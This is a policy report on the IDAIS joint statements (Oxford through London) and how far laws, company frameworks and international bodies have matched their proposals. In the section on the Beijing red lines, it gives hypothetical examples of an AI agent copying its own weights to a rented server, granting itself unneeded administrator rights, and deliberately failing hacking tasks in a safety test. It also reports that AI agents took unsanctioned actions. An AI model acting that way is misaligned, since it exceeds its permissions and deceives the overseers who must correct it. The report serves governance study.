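# Did governments and AI companies act on the proposals of the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

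## What did the IDAIS statements ask for?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings where scientists and governance experts, mainly from China and the West, try to agree on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and on what governments and companies should do about them. Five have taken place: near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024, in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026. Each produced a joint statement named after its city. The statements are requests without legal force, addressed mostly to governments and to developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

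Four computer scientists founded the dialogues. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), they wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for cooperation to prevent worst-case outcomes, including human extinction. The research group FAR.AI organised the first meeting. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped to develop it, later founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), the US non-profit that now runs the dialogues. SAIF began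 as a project of FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

The scientists also take their statements to people with power. According to IDAIS, they spent the second day of the Beijing meeting with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and met officials and technology executives again in Shanghai. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that the audience in Venice consisted of policy experts, including former heads of state.

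### Oxford: registration, shutdown and a third of the money

The first meeting ran from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park in Oxfordshire. According to Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute, more than twenty people came and some of them signed the statement. The statement came out on 31 October, just before governments met at Bletchley Park for the British AI Safety Summit.

In the version of the one-page statement that appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories recommended mandatory registration for the creation, sale or use of any model above a certain capability threshold. Registration would legally require people to tell the government about such a model, and was meant to help governments see emerging risks that they could not then see. The duty would also cover open-source copies and derivatives,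 which greatly widens its reach. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can download and alter them, so on a strict reading a university group that modified a powerful open model would have to register its own version. The signatories did not say where the threshold should lie.

The statements also asked governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers' information security and model safety. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments, risk management policies and predictions of how their systems would behave.

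The Oxford signatories also called for red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system may have, whatever the benefit. They did not yet name any, but they specified that a system that crossed one should be terminated immediately, along with all its copies. Governments were to cooperate to create and preserve the capacity to do this. It is hard to see how governments could do so for a model whose weights are already on thousands of private machines, which may be part of the reason for registering open copies. Developers would have to satisfy regulators, during training as well as before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross a red line.

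The best-known number in the series is one third. The Center for Human-Compatible AI text calls for leading developers to commit at least that share of their AI research and development spending to safety, and for government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". A company with an AI research and development budget of $9 billion would have to spend at least $3 billion on safety. The statement does not define safety spending, so a company that counted its spam filters would reach one third much more easily than one that counted only research on keeping AI under human control.

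### Beijing: five red lines

Five months after the Oxford statement, which had not specified the red lines, the Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), listed five. Its signatories described the list as incomplete and open to additions. The examples below do not come from the statement.

- Autonomous replication or improvement: unless people expressly approve and help, no system should have the ability to make copies of itself, to improve itself or to create new systems at least as capable. An AI agent that copied its own weights to a rented server, with nobody's permission, would cross this line. So would one that built a stronger successor on its own initiative.
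- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly. Suppose a company lets an agent manage its cloud account, and the agent grants itself administrator rights that the job does not require.
- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. A chatbot that could lead a novice through the design of a nerve agent falls under this heading.
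- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, autonomously, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. An agent able to break into a hospital network and lock its records, with no person directing the steps, would be over the line.
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or how able it is to cross the other four. A model might recognise a safety test, for instance, and deliberately fail the hacking tasks in it.

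The red lines are worded differently, which matters for testing. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a system that could do the forbidden thing has crossed the line even if it never does it. The power-seeking line forbids only conduct, and only if that conduct is undue. The weapons line depends on how much the system helps its user, but it sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". The deception line matters to all the others because they are of little use if a model can hide whether it has crossed them.

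To enforce the lines, the signatories asked for immediate domestic registration, now of training runs as well as models, above a threshold set in either capability or compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used in training. A developer can estimate it before training starts but can only find out a model's capability by testing it, so a compute threshold lets a government learn about a model before it is trained. This passage does not mention open-source copies, which the Oxford statement had singled out.

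IDAIS also proposed an incentive for countries to align their regulations. Domestic regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, an international audit would check each country's regulations against the global standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Because the audit would judge countries rather than companies, a careful company in a country with lax rules could lose its foreign customers, which would give it a reason to lobby for stricter rules at home. The statement calls for multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms but does not specify who would run the audit.

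The proposals again called for developers to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also restated the one-third figure, asking developers and government funders to each spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety.

### Venice: thresholds, safety cases and a softer number

In Venice the participants turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is more careful and much longer than its predecessors. Its signatories praised the two intergovernmental AI summits held by then and the AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced models or study their risks) that states had set up as a result. They proposed three processes that the international community "should consider".

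Emergency preparedness agreements would commit national AI safety authorities to a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance). An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that states adopted the measures. Over time, it could also set standards for verification, with market access again the reward for compliance.

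The safety assurance framework is the most detailed proposal in the five statements. Developers would regularly test their models for dangerous capabilities and compare the results with early-warning thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. For the red line on weapons, a threshold might be the point at which a model can solve laboratory problems as well as a trained virologist, though it cannot yet design a weapon. Limited testing would be enough for a model below the threshold, but the developer of a model above it would have to produce a safety case before deployment.

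A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers in other safety-critical fields write them routinely. The Venice signatories wanted a stricter version, with a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. They also wrote that the science needed to control such advanced intelligence did not yet exist. Together, these two points imply that no model above the thresholds could be released until that science was developed, though the statement does not say this explicitly.

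States would require audits before deployment, by third parties with enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. For models above the thresholds, states "could" also let independent experts decide whether the developer may continue training or deploy. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks could shut a model down safely if someone ran it under conditions its safety case did not cover. IDAIS also suggested giving AI engineers an individual duty to protect the public, like that of doctors and lawyers.

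The remaining process was a set of global funds for independent research on safety and verification. Verification here means ways for a state to confirm what a developer or another state says about its AI, ideally without exposing secrets. Candidate methods included independent audits, software that records what was done, and mechanisms on the AI chips.

The Venice statement does not repeat the one-third figure. Its funds were to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. This is a different request, since the Oxford and Beijing figure applied to each developer's own budget, while the Venice funds would pool money from states, philanthropists and companies. The signatories never withdrew the earlier demand. But the new target is harder to check, because "significant" has no set threshold, whereas anyone with access to a company's accounts could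 tell whether it spent a third.

### Shanghai and London: the danger arrives

The Oxford signatories had written of an existential risk "in the coming decades", those in Beijing of catastrophe "within our lifetimes". By Venice the catastrophic risks could arrive at any time. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 moved at least part of the danger into the present: some AI systems, its signatories wrote, already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) picked out this sentence as the main novelty in a text that otherwise largely echoed the earlier ones. (Concordia AI works on AI safety in China, and its chief executive signed the statement.)

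The Shanghai signatories made three requests. First, frontier developers should provide safety assurance, which IDAIS summarised as mandatory safety evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. Second, the international community should set global red lines that outsiders can check whether a system respects, and an international body should coordinate the standards. IDAIS described these red lines as actions that AI must never take, whereas the Beijing red lines had mostly concerned abilities. Third, the signatories wanted investment in safe-by-design AI, meaning systems whose safety comes from how they are built rather than from filters added later.

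NetEase's *WAIC 2025* (2025), an article uploaded by a user of the Chinese portal, gives further details: third-party assessments, a function to switch a model off at any time, compulsory disclosure of risks and a permanent global oversight body. These broadly fit the earlier statements, but they need caution because the article is a user's upload. The off switch needs particular caution because neither Concordia AI nor IDAIS mentions it.

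The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, produced a statement mainly about people who misuse AI, from terrorist groups to lone individuals. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text. The signatories expected attackers with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and they thought some damage was already likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. Loss of control over AI, the main concern of the Shanghai statement nine months earlier, now appears among the "risks ahead". The statements have shifted from future risks towards present ones, but not steadily, since misuse was already a near-term worry at Oxford, where the signatories complained that users could easily bypass developers' safety filters.

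On cyberattacks, the signatories asked governments to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure, and to develop their own capacity to evaluate frontier models. They asked developers to give vetted defenders early access to new models, so that defenders can repair weaknesses before attackers find them, and to verify the identity of users of the most dangerous models. Their strongest request was that governments and developers together set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing before deployment and, where warranted, a delay, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They did not say whether that compact would be a treaty, a set of national laws or a contract between states and companies. They thought delay especially important for open-weight models, since nobody can recall one after release.

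The biological requests in the Tsinghua AIR text are even more specific. The signatories wanted only validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, to have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets until wider defences mature. They asked developers of open-weight models to study and adopt filtering of hazardous biological knowledge from training data, though they conceded that this would only slow the spread of such knowledge. They wanted authorities to get early access to test risky models, under a tiered system like the biosafety levels for laboratories. They also asked governments to coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, so that suppliers notice when a customer orders part of a dangerous pathogen.

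Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) presents the London statement as the next step in one series, and the conveners are the same. But the London statement does not use the words "red line", "registration" or "safety case", and it does not specify a share of research budgets. It keeps the earlier statements' idea of a capability threshold that triggers obligations, and applies it to two dangers that governments already recognise.

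### The proposals and their addressees

The table lists the main requests. Each can be graded as binding, if a law in a major jurisdiction requires it; voluntary, if governments or companies have promised it without legal force; or absent, if neither applies. The grades describe only how well later measures match a proposal. Showing influence requires separate evidence, because a government may adopt a matching rule without having read the IDAIS statement.

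| Proposal | Statements | Who should act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration of models above a threshold | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Governments |
| Independent third-party audits | Oxford, Venice, probably Shanghai | Governments, by requiring them of developers |
| Proof of safety from the developer, as a safety case or in another form | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Developers, with regulators or independent experts as judges |
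| At least one third of AI R&D for safety | Oxford, Beijing | Developers and government funders |
| Global research funds worth "a significant fraction" of AI R&D | Venice | States, philanthropists and companies |
| Red lines | Oxford (unnamed), Beijing (five), Venice (by reference to Beijing), Shanghai (verifiable) | States, with developers bound to comply |
| Shutdown of any system that crosses a red line | Oxford | Governments and developers |
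| Market access only for countries that meet global standards | Beijing, Venice | States |
| International body for standards and coordination | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | States |
| Emergency plans and incident reporting across borders | Venice | National AI safety authorities |
| Safe-by-design research | Shanghai | Governments and developers |
| Testing and delayed release under a legal compact | London | Governments and developers jointly |
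| Limits on access to dangerous biological capabilities | London | Developers, with government support |
| Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders | London | Governments |

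## Do developers now register their models, show that they are safe and spend a third on safety?

Registration has come closest to what the scientists asked for. The European Union already requires it, and New York will from January 2027. Companies have promised parts of the proof of safety, mostly on terms they set themselves. No leading developer or government appears to have promised to spend a third of its AI research budget on safety.

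### Registration: models in Europe, companies in New York

The European Union's AI Act ties registration to training compute. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, one serious enough to affect the European market as a whole. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The two-week period also starts when the provider learns that a model will cross the threshold, so a company planning a very large training run may have to give notice before the run ends, much as the Beijing signatories wanted.

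Compute is a rough guide to danger, so a provider can argue that its model is less capable than its compute would suggest, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that matches the most advanced ones.

A developer that publishes a model's weights is not exempt if the model is above the threshold. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25, which is far beyond the means of a typical university group. Europe therefore registers the open model but almost none of its modified versions, which the Oxford signatories had wanted to include.

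Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The evaluation unit has only 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

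The United States no longer has a federal reporting requirement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, the day before the Oxford statement, required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), Trump's own order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment.

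States have filled part of the gap. California's frontier AI law has applied since January 2026, and New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to match, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Only New York's law requires registration. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 through a portal that opened on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The Oxford signatories wanted governments to know about each model, but New York registers only the developers, so it will have to learn about individual models from the transparency reports that frontier developers must publish. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law,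 which does not contradict the Oxford statement's request for visibility for governments.

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The maximum European fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million. New York's new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

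China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023, two months before the Oxford meeting. They require a filing for any service offered to the Chinese public that could sway opinion or mobilise people, however small the model behind it. But a company could train a far more powerful model for internal use without filing. The accompanying security assessment deals largely with unlawful and politically unacceptable content. The duty to file is binding, but the government could not rely on it to learn about the dangers that the Oxford signatories had in mind.

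| Jurisdiction | Trigger | What the developer discloses | Enforcer | Open-source copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | 10^25 operations, or designation | Notice of the model, serious incidents, technical documents on request | European Commission | Covered only if the alteration used over a third of the original compute |
| US federal, 2023 to 2025 | 10^26 operations | Training activity, protection of weights, red-teaming results | Commerce Department | Duty fell on the company that trained the model |
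| California | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incidents; no registration | Attorney general | Groups below the revenue threshold escape the main duties |
| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus registration of the developer | State oversight office and attorney general | Groups below the revenue threshold need not register |
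| China | Public service able to influence opinion | Security assessment and details of the service | Cyberspace Administration of China | Covered when they power such a service |

### Proof of safety: the companies draw the line

Two months after the Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Such a framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined just before the Paris summit, as MLex (2025) reported, bringing the total to twenty.

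The commitments have eight clauses, most of which have a counterpart in the Beijing or Venice statement. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text of the commitments.

| Seoul clause | What the companies promised | What Beijing or Venice asked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities, checked by outsiders |
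| II | Set thresholds of intolerable risk, with government input "as appropriate" | Red lines common to all developers, with early-warning thresholds below them |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | A safety case, with quantitative analysis, for models above the early-warning thresholds |
| IV | Not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | The same result, but independent experts could decide |
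| V | "Continually invest" in the ability to do all this | At least a third of AI research and development spending |
| VI | Assign responsibilities and resources inside the company | Third-party audits, and a personal duty on engineers to protect the public |
| VII | Publish how they carry out the commitments, except for some sensitive information | Registration and disclosure to national authorities |
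| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all" | Auditors with access to staff, systems and records |

The main difference is that the Venice signatories wanted developers to convince domestic authorities, whereas under the Seoul clauses a company defines intolerable risk and then judges whether its own model poses it. One developer could set its limit at a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen, and another at a model that helps an expert design a new one. The second could then release a model that the first would have to withhold, without either breaking its commitment. Clause IV is still a strong promise, since a company that followed it would stop without a regulator telling it to.

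Twelve companies, all of them signatories, had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other eight of the twenty signatories had not: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight without a framework. More than half of the published frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so many companies either only just met the deadline or missed it. The total was still twelve in early 2026, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

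The Chinese record is better if we look beyond the list of signatories. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a framework with Concordia AI, along with results from its own risk evaluations (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). Chinese companies had also made domestic commitments that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found very similar to the Seoul text.

A published framework may commit a company to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining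 how much risk it would tolerate, which clause II calls for. Many thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

These scores call for some caution because the yardstick is demanding for such a young field, and one of the study's authors led the work it is based on. The scores also measure what companies write, so a company might behave more or less carefully than its document suggests. There is less evidence about behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), for example, relied on Anthropic's own survey answers when it rated the company's framework as substantially implemented.

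Some companies have since loosened their promises. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. According to Williams and Freund, it also stopped promising an "affirmative case", a written explanation of how it had reduced the risks from a model able to automate some of its research. The affirmative case was close to the safety case that the Venice signatories wanted. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a promise to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in narrow circumstances.

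Anthropic (2026) gave as reasons that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It also argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. This argument is hard to reconcile with clause IV, which makes no exception for competition, though the Seoul text does let companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic's reasoning also supports the scientists' case for regulation, because if no company can stop alone without falling behind, a company's promise to stop means little until its rivals are under the same duty.

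OpenAI's framework has similarly allowed the company, since April 2025, to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to cover models that could manipulate people or resist shutdown.

### Audits and testing before release

No law yet requires a safety case as strict as the Venice version, though Europe's rules come closest. Providers can comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code also asks for a report explaining why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, but the developer writes this report, and the AI Office does not have to approve it before release.

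An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require independent audits every year, starting on 1 January 2028 according to Latham & Watkins. It is the first US state law to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with a vague framework will pass more easily. California's law has the same weakness. It fines companies up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what would count as a violation. Such fines may even encourage companies to promise less.

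Governments have, at best, partly answered the London statement's call for a legal compact on testing before release. European law already required developers of the largest models to test them, and the Commission has since gained the power to run its own evaluations. In Britain, the AI Security Institute still depends on companies' cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

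Congress has considered going further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models. A House draft from June would require audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Both drafts would also restrict state AI laws, and the House draft would freeze those on AI development for three years. The scientists could therefore gain federal testing or audits but lose New York's register and the Illinois audit. Federal testing was still under discussion in October, when Senator Maria Cantwell included it in principles for legislation, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

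### A third of the money

The one-third figure also appears in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper whose authors include all four founders of IDAIS. It came out on 24 October 2023, four days after the Oxford meeting ended and a week before the statement. It is unclear from these dates which text had the figure first. The paper's version was somewhat broader, since Carrier Management (2023) describes it as a third for "safety and ethical use".

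No law or company promise includes the proposal to spend a third on safety. Clause V of the Seoul commitments gives no amount. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its own safety goals, but did not. The closest promise predates the Oxford statement. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the responsible team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that month that the team had never received the promised share.

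The leading developers do not report safety as a separate cost, so nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it. A rough substitute is the share of AI publications that are about safety, which the 2024 version of the scientists' paper, in *Science*, estimated at 1 to 3%. This is weak evidence about budgets, since companies keep much of their work secret and a safety paper can cost far less than a large training run.

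OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to *The Information*. A third of that is about $2.2 billion, or nearly $4.5 billion a year at that rate. This is about 450 times the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million in 2024 (University of Oxford, 2024). A comparison with OpenAI's internal safety budget would be more useful, but that budget is not public.

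One objection to any fixed share is that the same research often makes a model both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which then made chatbots much easier to sell. Counting all such work as safety spending could make it much easier for a company to reach a third, but excluding it would leave out some of the company's most effective safety work.

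Some spending is much easier to classify, however. Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological questions do not make its models more capable, and neither does an outside audit. Regulators could ask companies to report spending that is purely for safety separately from spending that also improves capabilities, and could set a minimum for the first kind alone. A minimum of a third would then be very demanding, probably more so than the signatories intended, and they would have to choose between a lower figure and a looser definition of safety spending.

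## Have states agreed on red lines or built international safety bodies?

States have not agreed on a general list of red lines. The international bodies they have set up test models, summarise research and host discussions, but none can forbid an AI system or shut one down. The presidents of the United States and China came closest to agreeing on a red line in 2024, when they declared that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The five red lines on the Beijing list cover help with designing weapons but not the decision to fire them.

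### The network of safety institutes

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, and the US government announced its own on 1 November. The Oxford statement came out between the two, on 31 October, so it can hardly have caused either. The British institute also grew out of a government taskforce that had been working for months. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of IDAIS, did have a voice in British policy, but through his own appointment to the taskforce's advisory board.

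At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member, and its institutes later formed their own network, CnAISDA. The Venice statement appeared in September 2024, between the Seoul agreement and the San Francisco meeting, so the scientists were asking for a stronger version of something governments had already begun.

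Britain and the United States then changed their institutes' missions. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on crime and national security, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers, but the department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

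The network's new name describes its work fairly well. Members run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model, sometimes in different languages, and compare methods and results. This is useful because a shared threshold means little if two countries test the same model and get different results. But the Venice signatories wanted a body that could hold states to common emergency measures. The network includes many of the right authorities, though not China's, but it has no power to check a member's rules or direct a response to an emergency. The US government also seems unlikely to give it such powers while the American member has orders to resist foreign regulation.

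Most national institutes are weak too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that have no frontier developer of their own. Almost every body that evaluates AI there lacks the power to act on what it finds. Such bodies may well find problems. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 Britain's institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

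### What the United Nations can do

In September 2024, the same month as the Venice meeting, a UN advisory body of 39 experts published its final report. It proposed an international scientific panel on AI, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a fund and a training network for countries with few resources, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The experts discussed an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but did not recommend creating one yet. Days later, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which included the proposals for the panel and the dialogue.

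In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military AI. The panel has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they could report, for example, that some models resist being switched off, but could not tell states to ban them. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It produces a summary by its co-chairs rather than a negotiated treaty.

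Neither body can therefore set or enforce a red line. At most, the panel can help prepare one by establishing which dangerous capabilities scientists can reliably measure, and the Dialogue can help by showing which prohibitions many states would accept. A binding red line would require a treaty or action by the Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto.

The US government objects even to the weaker bodies. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. He argued that freedom and sovereignty would help countries do better with AI than bureaucratic management would. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted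 against.

These objections matter more than their share of the vote, because many of the leading developers are American. Anton Leicht, a critic whose case Schwab and colleagues set out to test, argues that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. If he is right, the other 117 states could adopt any list of red lines without changing what the leading American companies build. The scientists who met in Beijing and Venice proposed to address this by making market access depend on compliance, but no group of states has tried this with red lines.

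### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A separate campaign has taken up the demand for red lines and set a deadline for meeting it. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, manage the campaign. Another organiser, Mark Nitzberg, directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded and which published the Oxford statement.

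More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. All four founders of IDAIS signed, as did FAR.AI, which organised the first dialogue. (The "SAIF" on the list is the Safe AI Fund, not the Safe AI Forum that runs IDAIS.) OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, but their companies did not sign. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed as a company, under its international name, Z.ai, although it was one of the eight signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published a safety framework.

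The signatories urge governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, and want the red lines to be operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms. The organisers would be content with a first step towards an agreement by then. This could be a resolution before the General Assembly that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or a ministerial statement from a group of willing states that launches treaty talks.

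The campaign leaves the definition of red lines to scientists and diplomats and does not endorse a particular list. The examples it gives overlap with the Beijing red lines less than one might expect.

| Subject | Beijing statement | Examples in the Global Call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | No system able to do this without people's approval and help | Almost the same, for "significant" improvement |
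| Weapons of mass destruction | No substantial help with designing them | No deployment of systems that help to develop them |
| Cyberattacks | No system able to carry out seriously harmful attacks autonomously | No uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Power seeking | No undue increase in a system's own power | No counterpart |
| Deceiving designers or regulators | No system able to do so consistently | No counterpart; a ban on AI posing as a human to users |
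| Shutdown | Not among the five, though the Oxford signatories had asked for it | No system that people cannot terminate at once if they lose control of it |
| Uses by people | Not covered | Nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, mass manipulation, harm to children |

The Global Call restricts more of what people do with AI than the Beijing red lines do, but less of what AI systems might do by themselves. For example, a company that built a highly capable hacking agent and kept it under control would cross the Beijing line on cyberattacks but not the Global Call's. The Global Call also has no line on deception, which is a larger gap because the other lines depend on it.

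The campaign's organisers cite the Beijing statement as a precedent. They call it a consensus of leading international experts and mention its line on systems that replicate or evolve without human oversight. In their list of examples, they attribute the same line to senior Chinese and American scientists. This is direct evidence that IDAIS influenced the campaign, or at least gave it a useful argument. But the statement is one of several precedents, alongside UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, the EU's AI Act, the Seoul commitments and the Council of Europe's AI convention, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The campaign is also a petition to governments rather than a decision by them.

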